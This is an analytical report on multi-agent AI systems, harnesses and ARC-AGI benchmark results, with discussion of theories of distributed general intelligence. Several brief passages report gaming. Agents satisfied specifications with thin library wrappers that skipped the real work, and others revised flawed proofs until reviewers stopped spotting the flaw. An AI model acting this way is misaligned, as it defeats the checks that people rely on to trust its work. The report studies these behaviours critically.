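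The models failed when Gloeckle and colleagues asked them for a complete version of any of the hardest sorting algorithms, Heapsort, Quicksort and Mergesort. The researchers then divided each algorithm by hand into three routines and specified what each routine had to do. The system completed Heapsort this way, using 357 agents in all. For Quicksort and Mergesort, it completed two of the three routines and failed on the hardest one. These results date from April 2026 and use models from 2025.

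Agents also sometimes met a specification without doing the intended work, for example by writing a thin wrapper around a library function that did the whole computation. When a language model began rejecting such programs, GPT-5's success rate in one test fell from 75.1% to 51.9%. A system that sets its own sub-problems needs some protection against this, because solving a badly specified one can be easy and useless.

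### Planning a proof that nobody has

An open problem has no existing proof to show how to divide it. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses separate agents to plan, prove and check, and ran it on 18 research projects that mathematicians had proposed. It solved five without mathematical guidance during the runs, at a cost of about $50 to $1,000 each. The experts who had proposed those five projects judged the proofs correct and original, and compared three of them to work in specialist journals.

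For harder problems, a planning agent writes a list of precise intermediate claims and shows which depend on which. A prover then writes a proof that follows the plan, and verifiers check it without seeing how the prover arrived at it. If the proof fails, another agent decides whether the fault lies in the proof, in part of the plan or in the whole approach. The system then rewrites only what was at fault. An and colleagues added this step because models tended to drop a plan at the first difficult point and wander from one strategy to another.

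Planning helped QED solve two probability problems. In one, a lamplighter walks at random on an endlessly branching tree, switching lamps on and off, and the task is to work out how likely the lamplighter and all the lamps are to be back as they started after many steps. GPT-5.5 Pro tried each problem five times independently, and all ten attempts left out essential steps. QED's simpler mode, which repeatedly writes and checks proofs without a fixed plan, also failed on both. With a separate plan, QED solved both, in proofs of 20 and 15 pages.

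QED's runs on the two problems cost $1,000 and $200. Five single attempts would normally cost far less, so that comparison doesn't hold cost equal. The comparison with the simpler mode is fairer, since both modes could keep trying. An and colleagues present it as a diagnosis of two cases, not a measured success rate. Still, it is good evidence that by mid-2026 a system could sometimes decide for itself how to divide a problem with no known solution.

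QED's planner divides the problem, but unlike in factored cognition, a single prover writes the entire proof and can see how the claims fit together. The result therefore supports careful planning in small steps, but it doesn't show that workers who each see only one step could have done the same.

QED's checks were also unusually good. Verifiers running GPT-5.5 examined 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, and the experts agreed with all 17. With so few cases, the error rate among accepted proofs could still plausibly be as high as about 16%. A strict verifier can reject bad proofs, but it can't supply a missing idea. Most of the projects remained unsolved within the budget, including several well-known open problems. One was to determine whether a random path in three dimensions that never crosses itself ends up much further from its start, on average, than an ordinary random walk.

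### Mathematicians and agents together

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that leaves more of the planning to a person. A coordinator discusses the goals with a mathematician, then sets up several lines of work. Each line has its own coordinator, which can call on agents that search the literature, write code, attempt proofs or review drafts.

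The mathematician Marc Lackenby used it on an open question about finite groups. A group can be described by a list of generators and relations, and the question was whether every finite group has a description in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite. One line of work began by looking for descriptions without this property and found two. These didn't settle the question, because the same groups might have other descriptions with the property. One of the reviewing agents then noticed a method that might prove the answer was yes.

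Another review found a gap in the resulting proof, and the system reported it. Lackenby saw "a really, really clever proof strategy" in the failed draft and knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof. The important idea grew out of failed attempts and criticism, as the first view of insight predicts, but filling the gap needed someone who knew the field well enough to recognise the draft's value.

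In another case, the system collected papers and known pitfalls for a problem about Hamiltonian systems, a mathematical description of motion. It gave all of this to Gemini Deep Think, Google's reasoning system, which produced the key lemma in a single call. This case fits the second view better, because the idea came from one model, using context the other agents had prepared.

The system also ran without human help on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. In May 2026 Zheng and colleagues reported that it had solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), the highest score of any system tested by then. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mostly runs on, scored 19%. The system solved three problems that no earlier system had, but failed on two that others had solved. It had up to 48 hours for each problem and no limit on model calls, whereas the usual test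 limits the number of tokens. The gain may therefore come from the extra computation, better tools or the way the agents divided the work.

Zheng and colleagues doubt that anyone can plan exploratory mathematics in advance, because finding the right sequence of steps amounts to solving the problem. This is a serious objection to dividing the work first and solving it afterwards. It is less serious for a system like QED, which treats its first plan as a guess and only has to recognise a bad plan and replace it. But in Zheng and colleagues' experience, the models of spring 2026 were far worse than people at deciding what to do when a plan ran into trouble. Sometimes the agents revised a flawed argument until the reviewers could no longer find the flaw, and sometimes they argued in circles and their reasoning got steadily worse.

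### Research without a reliable check

Outside mathematics, it is usually harder to tell whether a plan is failing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it is meant to handle. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and separate funds for experiments, and they could delegate work to subagents.

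They did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the new ones as if for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable, and both reviewers said the ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents often dropped them after small experiments that couldn't show whether they worked. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five hours. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for would not work.

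These agents had plenty of checks, so they should have done better if insight were only a matter of taking small steps and checking them. Their reviewing subagent never accepted a draft, and it found many of the same faults as the human experts. But it listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They needed to judge which criticism meant that the whole approach was wrong, and more reviewers would not have helped much with that.

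The test was limited to two questions. The reviewers had already answered these questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. A software fault reset their sessions 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agents lost some context each time. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. When the team repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, the agent found better data but again ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. The results cover two models from mid-2026, and the team plans to test stronger ones.

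The team also disagrees about the cause. Some members blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into their early conclusions. If an agent gets locked in because its context is full of its own failed attempts, dividing the work among copies might help, since a fresh copy would see only the question. The agents could have started fresh copies at any time but rarely did, though they often used subagents for other tasks.

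## What the surrounding system added on the ARC puzzles

Software around a model can start fresh copies of it and control what information each copy keeps. Two results from 2026 on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, show how much this can change a score. Both have published scores and costs for one model with and without the software, or a close approximation of that comparison.

### Puzzles with a new rule each time

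The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019, in a paper that defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Here is a made-up puzzle of this kind. In the first pair, the input contains a four-cell red shape to the left of a two-cell blue one, and the output contains only the red shape. In the second pair, a six-cell green shape is to the left of a three-cell yellow one, and only the green shape remains. Two rules fit so far, "keep the larger shape" and "keep the shape on the left". In the third pair, the larger shape is on the right and still remains, so the second rule is wrong. The test input contains three shapes, and the solver has to draw the output grid with only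 the largest. Solvers get two guesses, and a guess counts only if every cell is right.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) why the puzzles should measure learning rather than memory. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't remember the answer, and comes with too few examples for ordinary statistical training. The puzzles use no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects and shapes. The foundation bases official scores on puzzles it keeps private.

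According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the foundation's 2024 contest showed the need for a harder test, and soon after it ended, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model did remarkably well on the original test. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve a puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the original test.

### Land's 29 attempts

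On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize announced that a system by Johan Land, an independent researcher, had scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2, the highest verified score at the time. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes how the system makes up to 29 separate attempts at each puzzle and then has a model judge them. GPT-5.2 makes 21 of the attempts, Gemini 3 makes seven and Claude Opus 4.5 makes one, so most of the attempts come from copies of the same model.

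Some attempts give the model the grids as rows of numbers, and others give it a picture. In a third group, the model writes a program that turns each input into its output. Land slightly distorted the pictures because exact ones did worse, perhaps by leading the models to reason about one cell at a time. If the first eight attempts largely agree, the system skips the rest to save money.

Next, three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads all the attempts, including their reasoning, and picks two grids or composes a new one. A judge's first choice gets two points and its second choice gets one. The two grids with the most points become the system's guesses.

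Land analysed a run on the 120 public puzzles, which contain 167 test grids. The table's cost column covers the whole run, and the other columns cover only the 130 grids on which the system made all 29 attempts.

| Kind of attempt | Number | Share of the cost of attempts | Grids that only this kind solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 8 | 29% | 2 |
| Picture | 10 | 22% | 6 |
| Program | 11 | 49% | 7 |

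In one puzzle, the solver must find a small region and magnify it. Seven of the ten picture attempts succeeded, but only one text attempt and no program did. Another puzzle requires following the edges of shapes, and only programs solved it. Changing the form of the question can therefore help one model solve a puzzle it would otherwise fail, while repeating the same prompt might not.

The judges sometimes picked a correct answer that a vote would have missed. In a puzzle about stamping a pattern onto a grid, twelve attempts gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one gave the right answer. The judges found that the attempts used the same stamp but handled the edge of the grid differently. They used their two guesses to cover both possibilities, and one was correct.

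The judges could also side with a mistaken majority. In another puzzle, the examples show water flowing downwards, and the test grid adds walls that block it. Most attempts ignored the walls, and the judges discarded the few that didn't as outliers. On some puzzles every attempt failed, including all 29 at a puzzle with shapes that a person might see as spaceships. The solver has to move coloured particles from the exhaust end of each ship to its nose.

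At least one attempt was right on 144 of the 167 grids, or 86%, which is the most a system could solve by only picking among its members' answers. Land's system solved 128. On one of these, every attempt was wrong, and a judge got the right answer by combining the correct parts of several. The judges composed new answers 17 times in the run, but this was the only grid the system solved that way.

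### Where the gain came from

Land's system cost $38.99 per puzzle in the official run. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle, so the system scored 20 points higher at about 20 times the cost. Land did not run the obvious equal-cost comparison of having GPT-5.2 attempt each puzzle 20 times in the same form and choosing the answer by vote.

His data still allow a rough estimate of what the judges contributed. If the system had submitted the two most common answers, it would have solved 120 of the 167 public grids, or 72%. The judges raised this to 77% and accounted for 13% of the total cost. Most of the advantage over a single call therefore came from making many attempts in several forms, and about five points came from comparing the reasoning.

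One model probably could not have gained as much by thinking longer. GPT-5.2 Pro, a version that uses more computation, cost $15.72 per puzzle and scored 54.2%, only 1.3 points more than ordinary GPT-5.2. These conditions favored splitting a budget among separate attempts, because extra thinking by one model had almost stopped helping and no messages had to pass between the attempts.

The costs are somewhat uncertain. On the public puzzles, the system scored 76.1% at $19.69 per puzzle, a cost Land thinks is more representative. In the official run, failures of OpenAI's service probably forced many repeated calls. That run also lacked the tool that lets a model test its programs as it writes them. Each score comes from a single run. With 120 puzzles, chance could move a score of 72.9% by about eight points either way, which is much less than the system's lead over GPT-5.2.

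Land also tried making the attempts build on one another. One version first generated hints and then solved the puzzle, and another identified the objects, then the rule, then the answer. Both made the attempts more alike and did worse on hard puzzles. Detailed instructions about how to reason had the same effect. Land observed this during development, without controlled comparisons, but it fits the finding that debate removes variety from a team.

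### What later models did alone

Nine days after the announcement, Google reported a score of 84.6% for a new version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, its extended reasoning mode. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto called the model's cost per task negligible. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% the same month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

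Land had submitted his system on 15 December 2025, so the nine-day gap understates how long it took to be overtaken. Still, within about two months of that submission, one company's product did better than an elaborate system built on three companies' models. Land had predicted that his design would score higher with stronger models but that its lead over the best of them would shrink.

Some of the shrinkage is expected because a stronger model leaves fewer failures to fix. GPT-5.2 failed on 47% of the puzzles and Land's system on 27%, so it removed a little over two-fifths of the failures. If a similar system removed the same share of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, the score would rise from 92.5% to about 96%, a gain of three points instead of twenty. Nobody has published that test, so it isn't known whether combining attempts stopped helping or just had fewer failures to fix. The remaining puzzles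 may also be ones that every attempt gets wrong.

It is also unclear whether single models produced the later scores. Google describes Deep Think as exploring several hypotheses in parallel before it answers, so the comparison may be between a search that Land built outside the models and one that Google built inside its product. The February leaderboard had the same problem. Land compares his system with "standalone" models, including Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%, but his table credits that entry to the company Poetiq and labels it a refinement system.

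But parallel search alone can't explain Deep Think's improvement. The preview version that Google released in December was already described as searching in parallel, and it scored 45.1% at $77.16 per puzzle. It cost twice as much as Land's system and scored 28 points less. The next version's rise to 84.6% must have come at least partly from better reasoning on each path, a better way of choosing between paths, or training that suited the puzzles.

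The foundation suspects the last of these. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that a developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. A model trained this way has less to work out on a new puzzle. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. These are the usual ARC colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, so the model had clearly seen such puzzles before. This doesn't show how much of its score came from familiarity, but it makes rising ARC-AGI-2 scores weaker evidence of general reasoning than they would be if the puzzles were unfamiliar.

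### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), this is the first major change of format since 2019, and the games were meant to require exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that the coloured cells form a maze with guards and moving patrols. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from earlier ones.

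The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person finished a level in 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. With 100 actions it gets 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so a model can raise its score by working out the rules from few observations. Later levels count for more than early ones.

The foundation says people can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it on their first attempt. But OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

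The foundation at first refused to count scores from specially built harnesses, and it had evidence to support this. Researchers at Duke University wrote a harness while looking at three of the games, and it was then tested on two others. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one, but the score stayed at 0% on the other. The foundation concluded that such gains don't carry over to unseen games. But the harness wasn't designed for either of the two test games, so the results suggest that gains carry over unpredictably. Extra software also doesn't always help. ARC Prize noted that one prize-winning entry in the 2026 contest had its best run with all its additional machinery switched off.

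### A harness that discarded the model's reasoning

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and short notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

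OpenAI changed two settings. The first kept the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next. The second, called compaction, replaced old parts of the conversation with a summary instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI had a reason to want a better score, since Claude Opus 5 had just reached 30.2% in the official test. Sol's 38.3% isn't comparable with that score, because the public games are easier than the private ones. But OpenAI's before-and-after comparison used the same model and the same games.

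Chollet largely accepted the argument. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that every customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost.

### One model, two harnesses

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models. Astra receives everything it needs to play, but it has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features OpenAI designed for the model, preserved reasoning and compaction. The table gives the score and the average cost per game on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses for official tests of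 commercial models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $475 | 98.6%, $315 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $678 | 98.4%, $330 |
| High | 54.8%, $740 | 99.9%, $342 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $874 | 98.4%, $351 |
| Low | 17.5%, $694 | 98.0%, $387 |
| None | 35.2%, $905 | 96.7%, $426 |

The most commonly quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both versions ran at maximum effort, the one with the adapter scored 36 points higher and cost a third less. Across all the tests, runs with the adapter were about 3.7 times as fast, and on games that Astra solved both ways they used about half as many tokens. The adapter therefore passes the equal-cost test easily, which few of the teams in earlier sections did. Both versions still cost much more than human testers. The cheapest run cost about $315 per game, whereas the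 foundation paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one finished.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. With reasoning effort set to none, the adapter added 61 points, even though there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction or some other difference in how the adapter handles the conversation may therefore matter more than preserved reasoning. ARC Prize reports only their combined effect.

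Astra's visible notes show what it had to do under the Standard harness. It invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a plan to move two coloured mechanisms in order. The notes kept enough information for Astra to score 62.7%, eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the same harness. TNW criticises news reports, including its own, for comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% with the adapter, because that comparison combines the effects of a better model and the adapter.

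### What ARC Prize and OpenAI concluded

ARC Prize decided to publish both scores in future because the Standard harness score compares companies' models under equal conditions, while the adapter score shows how well a model can do with the features its developer built for it. With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On OpenAI's launch page, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

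ARC Prize does not consider Astra a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the real world, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve them with the Standard harness. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that people may look back on Astra as the model with which AGI was created.

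Training may also have raised scores on the games. Developers have known their format since July 2025, when the foundation released three games as a preview. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5, which improved a lot on ARC-AGI-3, improved much less on a private set of puzzle games called Witness. In a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Astra came out later, so training may have raised its scores too, but that can't explain the gap between its scores with the two harnesses, because both used the same model.

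Later models can hardly improve on 99.9%. Newer models had appeared by November 2026, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, led a general ranking of models. On ARC-AGI-3, only the Standard harness leaves much room to tell such models apart.

### Adding an ability or letting one show

A harness adds an ability when it supplies something the model could not have produced. If it only removes an obstacle, it reveals an ability the model already had. The clearest case of adding is a program that the foundation released as a warning, which scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people made. All of its skill comes from those people. An engineer who writes a strategy after studying the games also supplies skill, though to a lesser degree.

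The adapter is close to the other extreme. It contains no information about the games and mostly preserves the model's own work. If these memory settings supplied the ability to play, GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model, should have done nearly as well with them as Astra. But Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra got nearly everything right on the harder private ones. The two tests used separate implementations, but a difference that large probably comes from the models.

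The human testers could remember their thoughts between moves without writing them down, so in this respect the adapter is closer than the Standard harness to the conditions under which people played. One could still object that memory is itself an ability the foundation meant to test. Choosing what to write down is part of the task with the Standard harness, and Astra did it imperfectly. The adapter also preserves only a record of one game, which is different from learning something that lasts.

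A tool such as a code interpreter is harder to classify. In another test, with the PRO-LONG harness, Astra could write and run programs. It wrote three for the maze game, to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. Astra devised the programs, but a computer ran the searches, and ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Land's system is also hard to classify. Its attempts usually contained the right answer already, but Land chose the forms of the question after tuning the system on the public puzzles.

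The foundation expects the most general ideas from outside harnesses to end up inside the developers' products. Chain of thought, for example, began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. Memory for long games seems to be following the same path. Before ARC-AGI-3 was released, the company Symbolica AI solved all three preview games with an orchestrator that left the playing to subagents and read only their short summaries, which kept its context window from filling up. Compaction now gives a single agent summaries of its own earlier play. Some of the multi-agent system's advantage may therefore have come from the summaries, and anyone comparing it with a single agent that kept losing its memory would have credited that part to teamwork.

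## General intelligence spread across many agents

In most of the collections so far, a designer chose the members and decided how they would work together. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that general intelligence may first appear in a looser network of agents that many companies and people have built for their own purposes. No single agent would be generally intelligent, but together they could do any task that people routinely do. The researchers put forward this patchwork hypothesis mainly to warn that most safety research deals with one powerful system at a time.

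### How a patchwork could form

The argument starts from the jagged intelligence of current agents, which fail at different things, partly because their harnesses differ. A harness built for legal research contains knowledge of legal research, which makes the agent better at that work and often worse at other work. Tomašev and colleagues add that most models could complete only software tasks that take a skilled person less than three hours. That limit is out of date, because in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the research organisation METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

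Cost also encourages specialisation. The strongest model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the strongest models became much cheaper, a small model trained for one job might still cost less. This explains why there would be many agents, but not why they could do more together. If a cheap agent reads invoices that an expensive model could also read, the network saves money but gains no new ability.

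Agents from different companies also need a common way to connect. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to reach data and tools, and in 2025 Google published Agent2Agent, a protocol for messages between agents. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents. While connecting an agent takes a lot of work, the network stays sparse. If it took almost none, the network could grow very quickly.

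The network then needs a way to match tasks to agents. If a central orchestrator does this, improving the orchestrator could quite suddenly make the network a general intelligence, even if the agents themselves don't change. Agents could also find one another through directories and buy the skills they lack, without central control.

A network that contains the best available model can always give that model the whole task, so a well-run network should never be much less capable than its best member. The hypothesis is therefore mainly about timing, since it requires a period when the network can do everything people do but no single model can. That period might be short, as Land's brief lead on ARC-AGI-2 suggests.

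### Four agents and a financial report

Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a group of agents that produces a financial report. Agent A takes the request and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines everything into a summary. The researchers conclude that the group can do financial analysis, which no single agent in it can do.

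But these agents differ mainly in their tools. With a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter, Agent A could probably produce a report by itself. The group might still do better, as centralised teams did on financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' comparison, but the example is supposed to show a new ability rather than an improvement in quality.

The example would be stronger if the agents had information they could not share. A hospital's agent might answer questions about patient records that the hospital may not share, and a manufacturer's agent might have information about faults that the manufacturer keeps secret. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that markets are useful because knowledge is scattered among people in this way and no central planner can collect it all. A network of agents could then do things that no single agent could, however intelligent.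 The reason would be who owns the information, which has little to do with the limits of language models.

### How to recognise one

A network might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing, because nobody tests whole networks. To pass Tomašev and colleagues' test, described in the first section, a network must solve a broad range of tasks that no member could solve alone. Monitors could check for this by tracking the hardest tasks that any group of agents completes and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also map which agents exchange messages and look for stable, busy clusters, or "intelligence cores". This would be difficult because agents can be copied, deleted and restarted, and because the change might be so gradual that it has no clear date.

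Taken literally, the test is too strict in some cases. Suppose one model reaches the human standard in nine of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, and another model supplies the tenth. Together they would cover all ten, but they could still fail the test because the tasks that need both of them might fall within a narrow range. The test is also too lenient, because it doesn't specify how much time or compute an agent gets when working alone. A group of a hundred agents may solve a task that one agent fails in an hour but would finish in a week.

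Tomašev and colleagues accept that a network could hire human experts for narrow jobs and still count as a patchwork general intelligence "in a weaker sense", provided that the network alone sets the goals and coordinates the work. They also describe a mature economy of agents in which people mainly orchestrate and verify. That economy would fail their own condition because people would be doing the coordinating.

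### Drexler's comprehensive services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had proposed a distributed form of general intelligence seven years earlier. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that researchers had wrongly imagined advanced AI as a single mind with goals. He would start from what AI systems do, which is provide services such as translation. His workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), give the argument in a few steps:

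1. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks.
2. Future systems will automate more and more of the tasks that people do.
3. Research and development consists of tasks, so AI can automate those too.
4. Automated AI research improves the technology that does the research.
5. This leads to AI services for practically every task, including the service of developing new services.

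The last step matters most because a fixed list of services, however long, would fail on the first task that nobody had foreseen. Drexler's system would develop a new service for such a task, which is why he writes that "Automated service development is general intelligence". This would answer Krakauer and colleagues' objection to collections that need a new expert design for every new task. The patchwork hypothesis is less clear on this point, because routing can only find skills that some agent already has or that several agents can combine.

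The service that develops other services may itself have to be generally intelligent. It has to understand an unfamiliar request, decide what would count as success, and find data or write a program. If one model does all that, the general intelligence is in that model, just as the chess skill is in the man inside Minsky's chess-playing machine. Drexler answers that development can also be divided among specialised tools, as it is among people in a laboratory. This is reasonable for training a better translator, where the steps are well known, but less convincing for a request that nobody yet knows how to turn into steps.

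Drexler also separates general ability from agency. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), he describes agents as useful products of the system but not central to it. He doesn't think a set of services amounts to one big agent, even if some of the services are agents. Tomašev and colleagues think it might, and they compare groups of agents to corporations, which some philosophers regard as having beliefs and aims of their own. A collection could pass a test of general ability in either case, since a complete set of services need not have aims of its own.

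Since 2019, AI development has moved toward single models that perform many tasks, unlike the separate services Drexler described. OpenAI published GPT-2 a month after his report, and its successors each use one set of weights to translate, write code and answer medical questions. His description is a better fit for the market, where companies sell these abilities as many separate products.

### People as parts of a global brain

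The philosopher Susan Schneider includes people among the parts. The argument of Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, has four premises:

1. AI becomes "hyperintelligent", which means either superintelligent or a "savant" that far exceeds people in some ways and has serious deficits in others.
2. At least one such system becomes a global brain, an integrated worldwide network that adapts as its parts interact and that includes or works with leading apps and search engines.
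3. People become nodes in this network by giving it information and receiving feedback.
4. If all this happens, those people are part of a global brain.

Schneider considers the first premise true because chatbots are already savants. She also accepts the third, since social media users already exchange information with algorithms that respond to them. She is less sure about the second because a global brain could have hidden capacities, but she thinks this premise will probably come true within five to ten years.

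Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that a network can do more than its best member. A single chatbot satisfies the first premise, and the network adds reach, sensors and users. Counting people as nodes makes general ability too easy to achieve, because a network that includes millions of people can do whatever those people can do.

Schneider also describes the "network identification problem". One app can serve several AI networks at once, and some members of a network may be hidden, so even specialists may be unable to tell where it begins and ends. Without clear boundaries, nobody can make an equal-cost comparison, because that requires knowing all the network's members, to find the best one, and its total cost.

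### A mathematical case for specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI*, try to prove that specialists beat a single model. Their first argument is that a single model has to compromise between tasks, a problem they call the Average Trap. Suppose that a model has one adjustable number, and that the best setting is 0 for one task and 2 for another. Suppose also that the loss on each task is the squared distance from its best setting. If both tasks count equally, the best setting for a single model is 1, which gives a loss of 1 on each task. Two specialists, each set for its own task, would have no loss.

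Their second argument is about how much data learning takes. The difficulty of a task depends on its dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe a case. They assume that a single model has to learn in the full space of all tasks, with dimension D, and that its error after N examples is proportional to N^(−1/D). K specialists share the same examples, each in a much simpler space with dimension d, and their total error is proportional to

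K(N/K)^(−1/d)

If D is 20 and d is 5, a single model needs about a million (2^20) times as much data to halve its error, while the specialists need 32 (2^5) times as much.

Both arguments hold only if one model cannot keep its tasks separate. In the first example, a model with two adjustable numbers could use one for each task, and the loss would disappear. Large models have billions of weights, and the prompt is usually enough to identify the task, so a large model might learn each task in its own simpler space, as the specialists do. Many models, known as mixture-of-experts models, even contain a router, a small part of the network that sends each token to a few specialised sections. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these models work on the same principle as their routing system, but argue that separate agents can also use tools, take many steps and form more complicated structures.

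The proof also treats tasks as perfectly separate. Real tasks overlap, so a model that learns mathematics may get better at programming. Dividing the training data among specialists would lose some of that benefit.

Liao and colleagues include routing errors in a fuller version of the theory. With more agents to choose from, the router sends more tasks to the wrong one. They conclude that total error first falls and then rises as the number of agents grows, so there is a best number of agents. In their formula, however, both parts of the error rise with the number of agents. Adding an agent helps only if it makes each specialist's task simpler, and the theory doesn't specify how quickly the tasks get simpler as agents are added.

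Liao and colleagues extend the argument to agents that pass work to one another. In that model, a job succeeds only if every agent succeeds, so long chains are fragile. They attribute the frequent failures of real teams to bad connections that amplify errors, and recommend adding critics or judges after long chains and votes or checks before critical decisions. They also say that most current systems are fixed pipelines "masquerading as true Agentic AI". That may be right, but it makes their position hard to test, because a defender could blame any team's failure on its design. The controlled comparisons described earlier suggest that the kind of task matters too, since every team structure did worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft.

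### A missing layer of coordination

Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, thinks language models already have most of the knowledge a general intelligence needs, but lack control over how they use it. He borrows psychologists' distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. He considers a language model System 1, even after training in step-by-step reasoning. He compares its knowledge to an ocean. Someone who casts a net without bait mostly catches common fish, and critics who see only those fish conclude there is nothing else in the water.

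The missing System 2 would have four levels:

| Level | What it does |
|---|---|
| Semantic anchoring | Gives the model enough cues to bring up the patterns the task needs |
| Trace–answer verification | Checks whether the written reasoning supports the answer |
| Persistence | Keeps a record of decisions, reasons and contradictions, so that the system can undo a mistake |
| Governance | Coordinates the agents and decides when to answer, revise or refuse |

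Chang gives a simple example of anchoring. He shows a model two sums in which the minus sign means plus, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, and then asks for 8 − 3. Every leading model he tested answered 11. He models this as a contest between the rule in the examples and the rule from training. Each rule has a score

S = ρ − d − γ log k

where ρ is how strongly the cues support the rule, d is how much the model's answers change when someone disturbs the prompt, k is the number of cues, and γ sets the cost of adding more. The model follows the rule with the higher score. A few cues can therefore change its behaviour abruptly, while too many can cost more than they contribute.

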